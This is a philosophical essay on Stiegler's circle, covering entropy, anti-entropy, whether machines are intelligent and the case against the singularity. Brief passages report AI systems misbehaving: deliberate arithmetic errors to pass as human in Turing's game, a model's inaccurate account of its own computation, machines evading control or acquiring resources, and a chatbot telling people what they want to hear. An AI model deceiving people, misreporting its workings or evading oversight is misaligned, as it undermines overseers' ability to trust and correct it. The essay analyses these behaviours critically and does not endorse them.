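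For this reason the two dangers can occur together and make each other worse. Whether people can stop or correct a misaligned machine depends partly on the machine and partly on the skills they have kept. If programmers can no longer follow complicated code unaided, they are less likely to notice that a system has written something harmful into it. Someone who fears misaligned superintelligence therefore has reason to worry about artificial stupidity as well.

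Falk accepts that superintelligence is possible but thinks it distracts the public from the more imminent problem of stupid machines. He adds that even a stupid machine can evade human control, for instance by appealing to stereotypes or distancing people from reality. This weakens the distinction between superintelligence and machine stupidity as separate problems, because how much control people lose depends on their judgement as well as on the machine's ability.

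Engineers have known a version of the problem for decades. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that automation leaves operators the rare cases it can't handle, while taking away the everyday practice that would prepare them. On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France flight from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, and the autopilot disconnected. The two copilots at the controls had no training in flying by hand at that altitude with unreliable speed readings. They let the aircraft stall, and all 228 people on board died. The French investigators recommended regular practice in manual flying, including at high altitude.

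## Computation, entropy and what cannot be calculated

In the Shanghai lecture, Stiegler complained that artificial stupidity accelerates entropy. Physicists measure entropy in joules per kelvin, and a pilot who forgets how to fly by hand has not obviously changed any such quantity. Stiegler and the scientists close to him use similar names for several related concepts, ranging from entropy in physics to a concept of Stiegler's own. His case against calculation therefore depends on how much of the physical meaning his own concept retains.

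### From heat engines to organisms

The German physicist Rudolf Clausius named entropy in 1865, building on Sadi Carnot's study of heat engines. When a small amount of heat Q enters a body at absolute temperature T, the body's entropy rises by at least Q/T. The entropy of an isolated system, which exchanges neither energy nor matter with its surroundings, never falls. In 1877 Ludwig Boltzmann explained why, with a formula that physicists now write as S = k log W, where S is entropy, k is a constant and W is the number of microscopic arrangements that would look the same to us. Milk spreads through coffee because its molecules can be arranged in far more ways throughout the cup than in a single drop.

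In *Anthropocene, exosomatization and negentropy*, the opening chapter of *Bifurquer*, Montévil, Stiegler and colleagues describe entropy as increasing when more probable features replace improbable ones. They add that this erases the past. For example, nobody can tell from a cup of milky coffee where the drop of milk fell in. Entropy also explains how a metal can become scarce even though its atoms survive. Copper scattered over thousands of rubbish dumps is much harder to use than the same copper in one deposit.

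In 1948 the American engineer Claude Shannon gave "entropy" a second sense, in telecommunications. If a source can send several messages with probabilities p, its entropy in bits is H = −Σ p log₂ p. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and a coin that always lands heads has zero. H measures how uncertain a receiver is about the next message, whatever the message means. The formula has the same form as one in statistical physics, but it doesn't involve heat or temperature.

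Montévil and colleagues reasonably object to using Shannon's theory to measure meaning. They also write that a constant sequence of binary digits has maximum information in Shannon's sense. In Shannon's theory, however, a source that can only repeat one digit has H = 0. Their statement is correct only under another convention, which goes back to the physicist Léon Brillouin and defines information as maximum entropy minus actual entropy. The choice of sign matters later, when Stiegler calls uniformity entropic.

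In *What Is Life?* (1944), the physicist Erwin Schrödinger proposed that organisms maintain their order by taking in negative entropy, for instance in food. This doesn't violate the second law of thermodynamics, because an organism is not isolated, and the entropy of its surroundings rises by at least as much as its own falls. Brillouin shortened the term to "negentropy", and *Entropy and the City* (2024) recounts how people who studied cities later came to treat them as metabolic systems of the same kind. Stiegler accepts that, strictly speaking, negative entropy doesn't exist, and that life only delays the general tendency toward entropy for a while in one place.

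The chemist Linus Pauling called Schrödinger's idea vague and superficial. Montévil and colleagues object more precisely that low entropy is not the same as organization. A major glaciation would lower entropy by cooling a region, but it would also kill most of what lives there. Conversely, a cell relies on diffusion, which produces entropy, to carry substances where it needs them.

### Anti-entropy and anthropy

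Longo and the physicist Francis Bailly therefore looked for a separate measure of biological organization. Bailly and Longo (2008), in *Biological Organization and Negative Entropy*, define complexity as K = −cS⁻, where c is a positive constant and S⁻ is a negative entropy that only living things possess. They divide K into three weighted parts:

K = αK_c + βK_m + γK_f, with α + β + γ = 1

K_c reflects how many distinct lines of cells have formed, K_m the shapes of the organism's structures, and K_f its working relationships, such as networks of neurons. Bailly and Longo also add two principles to thermodynamics: K is never negative, and it does not decrease while life establishes and maintains its organization. They say these principles are compatible with physics but have no meaning for inert matter.

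This step goes beyond physics, because K is a pure number that no calorimeter can measure, and somebody has to choose the weights. Bailly and Longo used their framework to reconstruct the biologist Stephen Jay Gould's curve of how living matter is distributed over levels of complexity, and they made a tentative estimate for a small worm, *Caenorhabditis elegans*. They later renamed the concept "anti-entropy". *Randomness and Multi-level Interactions in Biology* (2011) explains that anti-entropy does not cancel entropy, as an equal amount of negentropy would, because an organism keeps producing disorder as it maintains itself. *From Logic to Biology via Physics* (2017) still lists better quantification as a long-term project. Anti-entropy is a proposal in theoretical biology with some mathematics behind it, and biologists in general have not adopted it.

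Montévil and colleagues argue that an organism maintains its anti-entropy by renewing its organization and produces more anti-entropy by generating new functions. The small bones in a mammal's middle ear, for example, evolved from bones in the jaws of its distant ancestors. A complete list of what those jaws could do would not have included hearing in air with three linked bones. Montévil and colleagues call such novelties "unprestatable", meaning that nobody could have stated the possibility beforehand, let alone its probability.

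Stiegler extended the idea to human societies. He used the word *anthropie*, which sounds the same as *entropie* in French, for what Bishop (2023), in *Bernard Stiegler and the Internation Project*, defines as the entropy that human actions generate. Its opposite is neganthropy, and neganthropology is the study of how human techniques can speed up or slow this entropy. In Nanjing, Stiegler distinguished neganthropy from "anti-anthropy". An institution such as peer review is neganthropic, but it can survive as an empty form. Anti-anthropy is the occasional act that makes it work, as when a reviewer finds a mistake.

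Stiegler thought entropy was increasing at every level, and Alombert names three in *Entropie, ecologie, economie nell'era 'Entropocene'*: the thermodynamic, the biological, and the informational or psychosocial. Waste heat from a power station is entropy at the thermodynamic level, in Clausius's exact sense. The biological level requires Bailly and Longo's additions. Stiegler offers no formula for the informational or psychosocial level, where a language or a craft dies out. *Un avenir commun au sein de la société numérique* acknowledges that this use of the term borrows from physics to describe a state in which complexity shrinks and differences disappear.

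### Why a system that calculates everything should decay

Stiegler begins with programs that learn from records of the past. These estimate what usually happens and act on the estimate, so they favour what was already probable. In an essay of March 2020 that Biennale Warszawa republished, he identifies the probable with the tendency to eliminate diversity and the improbable with diversity itself. Living species and new ideas are improbable in this sense. A society that handed every decision to calculation would therefore use up the exceptions it depends on and have nothing to draw on when something unforeseen happened.

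Stiegler's example is the stock market crash of 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones fell by more than a fifth in one day. Many large investors were using similar programs that sold automatically as prices dropped, and each round of selling set off the next. According to Stiegler, the American authorities concluded afterwards that trading programs needed to differ from one another. The case, which can be explained without the concept of entropy, suits his argument well because each program was sensible on its own and the danger came from their similarity.

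The final step is less secure. In the Durham lecture, Stiegler said that knowledge is an open system because it always includes a capacity for disautomatization, and that automating it turns it into a closed system, which must eventually disappear. But a data centre draws electricity from outside, and a recommendation program that updates itself every night takes in new data. He must mean that the list of possibilities is closed, so the program can refine its categories but never replace them. The second law of thermodynamics does not apply to this kind of closure. The multiplication table, for example, has long been closed in this sense without decaying. Stiegler could answer that it survives because every generation of children works it out again. That is true, but then the danger would be neglect rather than closure.

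### The incalculable, bifurcation and reason

"Incalculable" can mean several things. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. His theorem also applies to people if they follow a fixed procedure. Henri Poincaré had earlier shown that some systems obey exact laws but can't be predicted far ahead, because tiny differences in their starting positions grow. The evolution of jawbones into ear bones is a third case, where nobody could have listed the possible outcomes in advance. Stiegler mostly means something close to this third sense, so neither Turing's theorem nor Poincaré's discovery proves his point.

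Stiegler uses "bifurcation" differently from mathematicians, for whom it occurs when a small change in a parameter alters how a system behaves. In the equation dx/dt = rx − x³, for instance, x settles at 0 while r is negative. Once r is positive, x settles at either √r or −√r, depending on a slight nudge. The equation doesn't predict the nudge, but it gives both possible values in advance. For Stiegler, a bifurcation is a change of course that nobody could have derived from the earlier probabilities, and he attributes the power to make one to reason.

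Montévil and colleagues illustrate such a change with Galileo's principle of inertia, that a body on which no force acts keeps moving at the same speed in a straight line. Nobody on Earth has ever observed this, because friction and gravity are always present. They argue that Galileo could not have derived the principle from data and that he posed it to make sense of all movements at once. They add that equal rights between citizens could not be deduced from the unequal societies in which people first demanded them. The political example is stronger, because Galileo did experiment with balls on slopes, and one can reach inertia by asking what would happen as the friction shrank to nothing. A program that fits curves can do the same.

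Stiegler takes the distinction between calculating and reasoning from Kant but adapts it freely. In his usage, the understanding analyses and sorts, while reason makes the judgement that settles what to do. He says that digital systems take over the analytical work and cause a "hypertrophy of the understanding" along with a regression of reason. A bank's software, for example, can sort loan applicants by a thousand variables, far more than any clerk could handle, but somebody still has to decide whether late phone bills should count against an applicant at all. Hypertrophy doesn't automatically lead to regression, because better sorting could leave the clerk more time for that decision, but reason does regress if the bank dismisses the people who used to consider it.

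In *La créativité du vivant face à l'émergence des corrélations*, Longo gives a mathematical reason for keeping such people. He and the mathematician Cristian Calude argued against Chris Anderson that larger datasets contain more regularities by chance. In any group of six people, for example, at least three all know one another or at least three are all strangers, so we learn nothing about a particular group by finding such a trio. The result shows that a regularity is not an explanation by itself. But it doesn't establish how often careful researchers mistake chance patterns for meaningful ones, because they can test a pattern on data they didn't use to find it.

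### Four candidate words

Longo applies these ideas to large language models. Given the words so far, a model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and his example is that "pizza" is a likelier continuation than "wood" for a sentence about Marie's favourite dish. Suppose that the model considers only four candidates, with these probabilities:

- pizza 0.5
- couscous 0.25
- herring 0.125
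- lentils 0.125

The negative logarithms to base 2 are 1, 2, 3 and 3. Shannon's formula therefore gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.125 × 3 + 0.125 × 3 = 1.75 bits.

If the program always picks the likeliest word, it writes "pizza" every time and the entropy is zero. Developers usually prefer some variety. In top-K sampling, the program draws at random from the K likeliest words, and in top-P sampling, it draws from the smallest set of likely words whose combined probability passes a threshold P. With K = 2 or P = 0.7, the program excludes herring and lentils, leaving only pizza and couscous. Their probabilities must again add up to one, so they become 2/3 and 1/3, and the entropy falls to about 0.92 bits.

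The example supports the first step of Stiegler's argument, since the procedure discards the improbable. It also shows that the discarding depends on an adjustable setting rather than a law of computation. Another setting, called temperature, can flatten the probabilities until all four dishes are equally likely, which gives an entropy of 2 bits. Applied to a full vocabulary, it would soon produce words that are not dishes, such as "wood". Longo says that developers add randomness to give an illusion of creativity, and he is right that chance alone produces nothing of value. Montévil and colleagues make the same point about evolution, where a novelty has to contribute to an organism's ability to last.

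Longo's account of the models is less reliable where he describes them as searching huge collections of existing sentences. A trained model can assign probabilities to sentences that nobody has ever written, so it doesn't necessarily share the limits of a search engine, though this doesn't settle whether it can originate anything.

### Does uniformity have high or low entropy?

In the example, cutting the list from four dishes to two made the output more uniform and lowered its Shannon entropy, and answering "pizza" every time lowered it to zero. This is a difficulty for Stiegler, who says that uniformity is entropic. Critics can charge him with equivocation, because he seems to borrow the word's authority from physics and information theory while using it to mean the opposite of what Shannon's formula measures.

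Physicists have long complained about such borrowings. *Entropy and Wealth* quotes Daniel Styer, who says teachers can't stop people from using "entropy" to mean "moral decay" but can warn students that physicists don't use it that way. According to *Towards Pragmatist Thermodynamics*, many physicists think the concept has no meaning outside isolated systems in equilibrium. Stiegler himself complained of "confusing conceptual transfers" between physics, cybernetics and information theory, and thought Bailly, Longo and Montévil had cleared up much of the confusion.

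An analogy can still lead to real physics. *Entropy?* recalls that in 1973 Jacob Bekenstein noticed a similarity between thermodynamics and the behaviour of black holes, whose surface area never shrinks in classical theory. He proposed that a black hole's entropy is proportional to that area. His proposal had a formula from which other physicists could derive consequences, which Stiegler's analogy so far lacks.

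The best reply on Stiegler's behalf is that he means the erasure of organized differences between places. Milky coffee looks uniform and has high entropy because molecules once in separate places are now mixed. He said in Durham that negentropy always exists relative to a locality, which fits this reading.

Shannon's own formula can express it. Suppose people in two towns of equal size name their favourite dish. The entropy of the pooled answers, minus the average of the entropies for each town, measures how much a person's answer reveals about where she lives.

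| Situation | Average entropy within a town | Entropy of both towns pooled | Difference between the towns |
|---|---|---|---|
| One town always says couscous, the other always herring | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Both towns say couscous half the time and herring half the time | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Both towns always say pizza | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

Moving from the first row to the second mixes the towns, like stirring milk into coffee. Entropy within each town rises while the difference between them vanishes, so Stiegler can call the change entropic without contradicting Shannon. Moving from the first row to the third also removes the difference, but without raising entropy anywhere. A culture in which everyone repeats the same sentence resembles the third row. The word "entropic" therefore suits mixing better than monoculture, although Stiegler clearly worries about both.

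Researchers could test the claim by collecting texts from many regions, schools or professions before and after they began using the same model, and comparing them with texts from groups that adopted it later. If the figure in the last column fell faster among the early adopters, that would support Stiegler. If it held steady, he would be wrong about the loss of local differences, even if writing within each group had become more predictable.

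This would measure difference but not organization, since a town with faulty keyboards would also stand out. A second test would have to determine whether the differences serve a function. For instance, doctors trained in different traditions may catch one another's mistakes, and one could measure whether their joint diagnoses get worse as their reasoning becomes more alike.

### Three claims about computation

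The vocabulary of entropy makes it easy to run together three claims that can be true or false independently.

Physics supports the claim that computation wastes energy. Kümmel (2024) writes in *Entropy and the Limits to Growth* that nothing happens without energy conversion and entropy production. Erasing one bit at room temperature releases at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat, and actual chips release far more. This limits how large and fast a superintelligence could be, but it doesn't show that one is impossible, because a human brain runs on about 20 watts. If anything, a machine's need for power gives it a reason to acquire resources, as Bostrom and Omohundro expected.

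The claim that computation homogenizes culture is a hypothesis about people and the systems they share, and the test with the towns would provide evidence for or against it. The hypothesis implies nothing about whether anyone can build a superintelligence, but it suggests that if everybody relied on the same one, they would tend to make the same mistakes together, like the investors of 1987, and fewer people would reason differently enough to notice. Longo thinks that merely expecting superintelligence already does some of this damage, because people who believe that machines will soon surpass them in everything see little point in studying.

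Only the claim that computation cannot produce anything new contradicts the forecasts. Montévil and colleagues define computers as automatic rewriting systems, and say that human work produces meanings that are neither in the data nor in any algorithmic combination of them. If they are right, I. J. Good's chain of self-improving machines would stop at the first design that needed a new concept. Recent discoveries by machines test this claim.

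Even if machines cannot be creative, that would not make a powerful one safe. The misalignment argument requires a machine to be good at prediction and planning, and such a machine might overpower people by combining known techniques faster than they could respond. Longo compares the output of language models to hurricanes, which take unpredictable shapes without being creative, but hurricanes are still dangerous enough that people evacuate the coast when one approaches.

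## Alombert and Hui on whether machines are intelligent

Stiegler's successors agree that calculation has limits, but they disagree about how to describe the machines that perform it. Anne Alombert thinks "artificial intelligence" is the wrong name for systems that only automate calculation. Yuk Hui also dislikes comparisons between people and machines, but he thinks many who deny intelligence to machines have an outdated kind of machine in mind. His main target is the American philosopher John Searle, and he doesn't name Alombert, but part of his objection applies to her too.

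### The chair that neither sits nor stands

Alombert rejects the question of machine intelligence altogether, comparing an algorithm to a chair. People use chairs to sit, so it makes no sense to ask how well a chair itself sits. In a conversation she published with colleagues, she follows Stiegler in treating intelligence as something people have together with their instruments, which means we can't sensibly ask how much of it an instrument has by itself.

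The chair analogy is weaker than it looks, because a chess program clearly wins or loses, while nobody can say what would count as a chair succeeding at sitting. In Shanghai, Stiegler defined intelligence as accomplishing a goal, conscious or not. A chess program easily meets that definition, so Alombert needs a stricter one.

Alombert has a better case against calling a product "an AI". In *IA, quo vadis ?* (2026), the philosopher Daniel Andler and the cognitive scientist Mehdi Khamassi point out that people use "artificial intelligence" for a property engineers want to give machines, for the research programme that pursues it, and for the systems built along the way. They keep the full expression for the property. A research programme can reasonably take its name from an aim it hasn't reached, as research on fusion power does, but a company that sells "an AI" suggests that it has already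 reached the aim.

### Simulating speech

Alombert takes her argument about simulation from Gilbert Simondon, a French philosopher of technology. Simondon observed that people don't calculate the way calculators do, since a calculator is electronic and uses a different number system. Two systems that get the same result therefore haven't necessarily performed the same operation, and to find out whether they have, one has to examine how each one works internally.

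To add 36 and 59, for example, a child adds 6 and 9, writes 5 and carries 1. A computer can add the same numbers in binary, as 100100 and 111011, to get 1011111, or 95. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how their language model Claude 3.5 Haiku did this sum. One part of the network approximated the answer while another computed its last digit, 5. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, its reply described carrying the 1, which shows that even a system's own explanation can be poor evidence of how it works.

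Yet the child, the computer and the language model all added the numbers. If a computer can calculate by a different method from the child's, Alombert needs another reason to deny that a language model can speak. She says that these models run calculations or programs written by people who could already speak, and who don't use such calculations to speak. This shows that the models produce language differently from us, which few people deny.

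Whether the difference matters depends on what AI researchers are trying to make. Andler and Khamassi distinguish a synthetic intelligence, made of the same stuff as ours, from an ersatz that does the same job in practice. Synthetic vanillin is the same molecule as the vanillin in a vanilla pod, while roasted chicory is only a substitute for coffee. Simondon's argument counts against anyone who claims to have made the synthetic kind, but not against someone who wants a substitute and admits it.

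Philippe Lemoine pressed Alombert on this point. He said that meteorologists model storms without claiming to know every law involved, and asked why a model of language should be different. She answered that meteorologists don't produce the storms they predict, whereas a language model produces language. When a phone suggests the next word and the user accepts it, the prediction comes true because the phone made it. She concludes that such predictions push people towards the most probable expressions. But her answer also weakens the contrast between simulation and reality, because a simulated sentence, unlike a simulated storm, is a real one that a reader can believe or act on.

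The distinction between result and operation is more useful for predicting failures. In many programming languages, adding 0.1 and 0.2 gives 0.30000000000000004, because binary can't represent a tenth exactly. A child wouldn't make that mistake. Two systems that work differently inside may give the same results on every test so far and different results on the next one, which is a good reason not to infer a machine's general competence from its exam results.

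### Turing's machines that deceive

Alombert argues that Alan Turing didn't claim that machines think in the ordinary sense of the word, although people often cite his paper "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950) for the view that a machine thinks if it can pass for a human in written conversation. In the game Turing first describes, a man tries to convince an interrogator that he is a woman, and a computer then takes the man's place. The computer therefore imitates someone who is himself pretending. Alombert interprets Turing as predicting machines that could deceive.

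Two details in Turing's paper support her reading. In a sample exchange, the respondent pauses for about thirty seconds before giving the sum of 34,957 and 70,764, and the answer is wrong by a hundred. Later in the paper, Turing says that a machine playing the game would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, since perfect answers would give it away. An experiment that Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in 2025 also fits her reading. Interrogators took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human in 73 per cent of five-minute conversations when it was instructed to adopt a human persona, but in only 36 per cent without that instruction.

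However, Turing devotes the last part of the paper to teaching a machine as one would teach a child, which goes well beyond deception. He also considers the objection that machines might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what people do. He calls the objection strong, but says it needn't trouble us if a machine can play the imitation game well. He predicted that by the end of the twentieth century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. Alombert still disputes this usage, so Turing was too optimistic, at least about how the word would be used.

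### What the name hides and what it teaches

Even an accurate name can mislead people about who is responsible. Alombert quotes a 1980 lecture by the philosopher Georges Canguilhem, who had supervised Simondon's thesis on technical objects. Canguilhem said that expressions such as "artificial brain" began as metaphors among scientists using legitimate research models. Advertisers then took over these expressions, which came to hide the decision-makers behind an anonymous machine.

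The word "learning", for example, makes an AI trained on books sound like a student, and nobody charges students for what they remember. If we say instead that a company runs statistics on copies of the books, people are more likely to ask whether it should pay the authors, and Alombert wants them to ask this. She prefers to call language models an industrial and automatic system of writing. In a chapter of a collective volume listed by EUR ArTeC (2026), a French graduate school, she describes AI as an "(anti)intellectual" technology.

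But "automatic writing" doesn't name the company either. It helps to say who did what, as in "the bank told its software to refuse loans to people who move house often". Someone who thinks the software is intelligent can say that just as easily, since intelligent employees also take instructions from an employer.

Alombert also worries about how comparing humans with machines affects humans. Such comparisons usually treat a person as a system that receives inputs, performs calculations and delivers outputs. If that is all we are, she asks, why shouldn't a machine replace us? She suspects that trying to make machines as intelligent as people can also be a way of making people as obedient as computers. For instance, a call centre that judges both its staff and its chatbot by the number of calls they close per hour will soon value in its staff only what the chatbot can also do.

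This claim about management is plausible but would need evidence from workplaces. It doesn't show that every comparison between people and machines is a mistake, and Alombert makes one herself when she says that humans can interrupt their automatisms and create something improbable. Her objection works better against comparisons on a single narrow scale.

### Hui's recursive machine

In Searle's 1980 thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book in English. People pass Chinese questions under the door, he looks up which symbols to send back, and those outside think he understands Chinese. Searle concludes that following rules for handling symbols is not enough for understanding.

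In *ChatGPT, or the Eschatology of Machines*, Hui (2023) objects that Searle's argument applies to a computer that still works like an eighteenth-century machine. Hui mentions the Digesting Duck, a mechanical bird that appeared to digest its food, and the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing automaton. The Turk is an odd example because a human player was hidden inside. Causality in such a machine is linear because each part moves the next, so a watch stops if one gear fails. Norbert Wiener's cybernetics introduced machines that use the results of their actions to adjust what they do next, as a thermostat does.

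Hui's general name for this is "recursivity". In the 2020 interview *Singularity Vs. Daoist Robots*, he describes it as a "looping movement of returning to itself in order to determine itself", with each turn open to unforeseen events. According to *Cybernetics for the Twenty-First Century*, he sees a precursor in Kant's account of reflective judgement.

A very small learning program shows what recursivity adds. Suppose that the program always answers a question by multiplying it by a number w, and that its developer gives it one example, in which the question is 3 and the right answer is 6. It starts with w = 1, so it answers 3. It then corrects itself by the rule

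new w = old w + 0.3 × (6 − 3 × old w)

and w becomes 1.9, then 1.99, then 1.999. The program approaches 2, although nobody wrote that number into it. A language model adjusts billions of numbers in a broadly similar way. When Alombert says that such systems execute programs written by people who can speak, this is true of the learning procedure but not of the numbers it produces. Hui's criticism therefore applies to that part of her argument.

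The argument from recursivity works less well against Searle. The man in the room could follow a rule book that contained loops, keep notes on his earlier answers and even carry out the correction above with a pencil. Hui recalls that the recursive functions of mathematical logic are equivalent to what a Turing machine can compute, and a man with enough time and paper can do anything a Turing machine can. If the man doesn't understand Chinese when he follows simple rules, adding loops gives Searle no reason to change his mind. Recursivity does change where the rule book comes from, since nobody who knew Chinese would have had to write it.

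Hui says that feedback gives machines "a preliminary and basic form of reflection", which is purely formal and so can't deal adequately with content. He agrees with Noam Chomsky and two co-authors that ChatGPT matches patterns, but says it does more. The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith distinguishes reckoning, the calculation that computers already perform, from judgement, and limits AI to reckoning. Hui thinks it is hard to say how much longer that distinction can hold. He adds that people have perhaps wasted too much intellectual effort on distinguishing machines from humans.

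### The singularity as an end-time story

Hui still calls the singularity a myth, and a harmful one when people present it as the near future. He starts from the philosopher Karl Löwith, who argued in 1949 that modern philosophies of history are secular versions of eschatology, religious doctrine about the end times. In the 1960s, Hans Blumenberg replied that tracing modern ideas back to theology misses what is new about them. Hui thinks that images of the end times similarly hide what is new about AI. But Blumenberg's reply can also help the forecasters, because neither the singularity's likeness to the Last Judgement nor Ganascia's comparison with gnosticism refutes I. J. Good's argument.

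Hui attributes the fear of AI to humans losing their central place in production. Artisans organized the work and used their bodies and intelligence to make up for the limits of simple tools. Simondon noticed in 1958 that information machines take over this organizing role. People who still see themselves as the centre become frustrated and panic. The technology industry makes this worse by announcing the end of one job after another and then working to bring it about.

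Hui proposes three premises for living with machines:

1. Suspend the stereotype of machines as imitation humans instead of suspending the development of AI, and build a culture in which machines serve as prostheses that help their users realize their potential. Hui refers here to the economist Amartya Sen, who judges social arrangements by what people are able to do and be.
2. Understand today's technology and how it relates to different human realities, so that it can help maintain biodiversity, "noodiversity" (a variety of ways of thinking) and "technodiversity" (a variety of technologies).
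3. Give up the apocalyptic view of history, and experiment with ethical ways of living with machines and other nonhumans.

The first premise seems to answer the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in AI development. But a government could both pause development and discourage the stereotype. Hui supports his view by pointing out that trains, cars and aeroplanes once caused great fear, while few people today worry that they will escape our control. But flying became ordinary partly because engineers spent decades imagining how aircraft might crash, so expecting disaster sometimes helps to prevent it.

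Hui also objects to the singularity on political grounds. In the 2020 interview, he opposes the unified global system that he associates with Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel, and wants different cultures to develop technology in different directions. Someone could share that wish and still expect the singularity to happen.

### The limits of AI and *Kant Machine*

In *On the Limit of Artificial Intelligence*, Hui (2021) asks what machines can't do if they have a formal kind of reflection, and he looks for the answer in how people define intelligence. He goes back to the dispute between Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI, and Hubert Dreyfus, who used Heidegger's philosophy to criticize the field. Minsky had said there was no generally accepted theory of intelligence and that AI was one particular way of modelling it. Hui describes the dispute as one between mechanism and organism. This exposes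 a weakness in Dreyfus's critique, because cybernetic machines behave partly like organisms.

He then broadens the concept by drawing on the Chinese philosopher Mou Zongsan. Kant denied that humans have "intellectual intuition", the ability to know things directly, without the senses. Mou thought the Chinese traditions showed that humans can have it. On this approach, AI is limited because it models only one conception of intelligence. That is a good reason to object if schools or governments adopt the engineers' conception as the only one, but it doesn't show how well a machine will do the tasks the engineers had in mind.

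Hui returns to the problem in *Kant Machine* (2026). According to *Book Review*, in the Journal for Cultural and Religious Theory, he asks what could count as an intelligent machine, whether machines can be moral and whether there is an algorithm for perpetual peace. In an interview summarized in Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Philosopher of technology Yuk Hui* (2026), he says that machines are becoming organic without becoming human. Machines that use feedback increasingly recover the way a spider regains its balance after losing two legs. But Hui holds that machines can't have moral autonomy in Kant's sense, the ability to give oneself laws on the basis of reason, because they always follow rules that someone else has imposed.

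Hui also denies that larger datasets automatically make machines more knowledgeable. He recalls Jorge Luis Borges's story about Funes, who forgets nothing and so can't generalize. The comparison suits an archive better than a language model. In 2024, Meta trained the smaller version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words, and stored the result in 8 billion numbers. That is nearly 2,000 tokens for each number, so the model couldn't retain most of the detail.

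In *The Thinking Machine*, the response e-flux published in July, Alex Taek-Gwang Lee (2026) argues that Hui uses "recursivity" for processes that have little in common. The following table adapts four of Lee's examples.

| Process | What returns | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| A recursive function, such as n! = n × (n − 1)! | The function's value for a smaller number | The definition |
| A thermostat | The temperature of the room | The temperature that someone has chosen |
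| Training a language model | The size of the error | The measure of error |
| Generating text with a trained model | The words so far | Usually, the model's parameters |

Lee adds that none of these processes amounts to reflection in Kant's sense. A determinative judgement applies a general concept one already has, as when a doctor recognizes measles. In a reflective judgement, one starts from particular cases and looks for a concept that fits them, as when doctors meet a disease that nobody has described. The small program above repeatedly corrects w, but it never checks whether 6 was the right answer. Lee argues that repeating a correction can't give authority to the standard it relies on.

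He also borrows Kant's example of a turnspit, a device for roasting meat that turns by itself once wound up. A complicated or unpredictable mechanism would not make it free. Hui and Lee therefore largely agree on moral autonomy. They disagree about how close recursivity comes to reflection, and Lee's distinctions make Hui's account look too generous. But Kant also thought that human actions, as events in time, follow natural necessity, so observing behaviour could not prove that a person is free either. The test can help to decide who is responsible for a machine's actions, but not what the machine will be able to do.

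The reviewer in the *Journal for Cultural and Religious Theory* objects instead that Hui's picture of moral life is formal and solitary. *Book Review* describes the immediate danger to institutions as an overworked person who leaves moral decisions to a fluent system.

### Where Alombert and Hui part

Alombert and Hui both reject the singularity, and would rather ask what machines do to people than whether machines or people are more intelligent. Alombert thinks it is meaningless to ask whether machines are intelligent, so no achievement by a machine could count against her view. But Hui ties his scepticism to a limitation that machines might overcome. In 2023 he wrote that they could move towards what people call the singularity only by dealing with content. He didn't say what would count as dealing with content, and models that inspect images, run programs and read the error messages already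 have some contact with what their words are about.

Hui's recent statements bring him closer to Alombert. In 2026 he said that nobody can outsource judgement to a weapon that selects its own targets or to a chatbot that tells us what we want to hear. This seems to contradict his doubts about Smith's distinction, unless he means that machines may come to give verdicts as good as a judge's but a person must still answer for them.

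### Giraud and the functional reply

A defender of the forecasts can accept all of Alombert's objections to the word "intelligence". In 1984 the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra said that asking whether machines can think was about as relevant as asking whether submarines can swim. A navy needs to know how far an enemy submarine can travel, whether or not its movement counts as swimming. The word "intelligence" can similarly be removed from the misalignment argument without changing the argument's predictions, because its first premise is about skill at prediction and planning.

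In France, Thibaut Giraud, a philosopher known on YouTube as Monsieur Phi, defends a stronger view in *La Parole aux machines* (2025). The book opens with the claim that humans have lost their monopoly on language, according to Anselin's review, *Robots parleurs* (2026). As a functionalist, Giraud defines a mental state by its causes and effects, whatever material it occurs in. He replies to Searle's Chinese room argument that the man in the room is only one component, and that the understanding of Chinese would belong to the whole room, including the rule book.

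Giraud's best evidence comes from looking inside the models, as Simondon demanded. Researchers trained a language model on written records of chess games, without showing it a board. They found that some of its artificial neurons responded to whether a particular piece was on a particular square. When they changed the values of those neurons, the model played as though the piece had gone. So the model used something like a picture of the board to choose its moves. This makes Alombert's usual description, "probable sequences of signs", seem incomplete, though it doesn't prove that the model understands chess as a player does.

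Giraud also accuses some defenders of human uniqueness of a motte-and-bailey argument, in which they make a bold claim and retreat to a safe one when challenged. They say that a machine will never perform a certain task, and when one does, they fall back on a difference that nobody can describe. Alombert makes both types of claim. A discovery could refute her 2025 claim that algorithms generate nothing new, but not her comparison with the chair. She can legitimately hold both as long as she doesn't use the comparison to defend the claim about novelty.

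Forecasters can't settle everything with a functional definition either. Andler and Khamassi say that examples are enough to show that a computer can play chess or propose a new molecule. But to know whether some tasks will always be beyond machines, we would need an agreed definition of intelligence, which we don't have. Giraud adds that it is very hard to prove that a model can't do something, because an untried prompt may bring the ability out. Sceptics therefore can't prove that machines will stay limited, but this doesn't show that the forecasters are right that machines will do everything.

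Anselin accepts that language models rival us at speaking if that means producing coherent text in conversation, but finds this less clear if speaking requires an intention, lived experience and a place in social life. He also cites the philosopher Éloïse Boisseau, who warns against crediting a machine with intelligence that lies in what people make of its output. Henri Verdier told Alombert that he had overheard his twenty-year-old daughter calling a man a bastard for writing his break-up letter with ChatGPT. She thought he should have written it himself, even if the letter was clear and tactful.

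## General organology as an alternative to the picture of AI as an agent

Verdier's daughter was judging a man, a program and a custom together. The letter offended her because people expect someone who ends a relationship to use his own words. Stiegler called the joint study of people, artefacts and institutions "general organology", and his followers use it instead of treating an AI system as an agent that pursues goals.

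### Three kinds of organ

Psychosomatic organs are parts of a living person, such as the hand and the brain, together with the skills they acquire. Technical organs are artefacts, from flints to language models. Social organizations include families, schools, companies and professions. The boundaries are loose. In Nanjing, for example, Stiegler counted language as technical because people produce it together and outside any one body.

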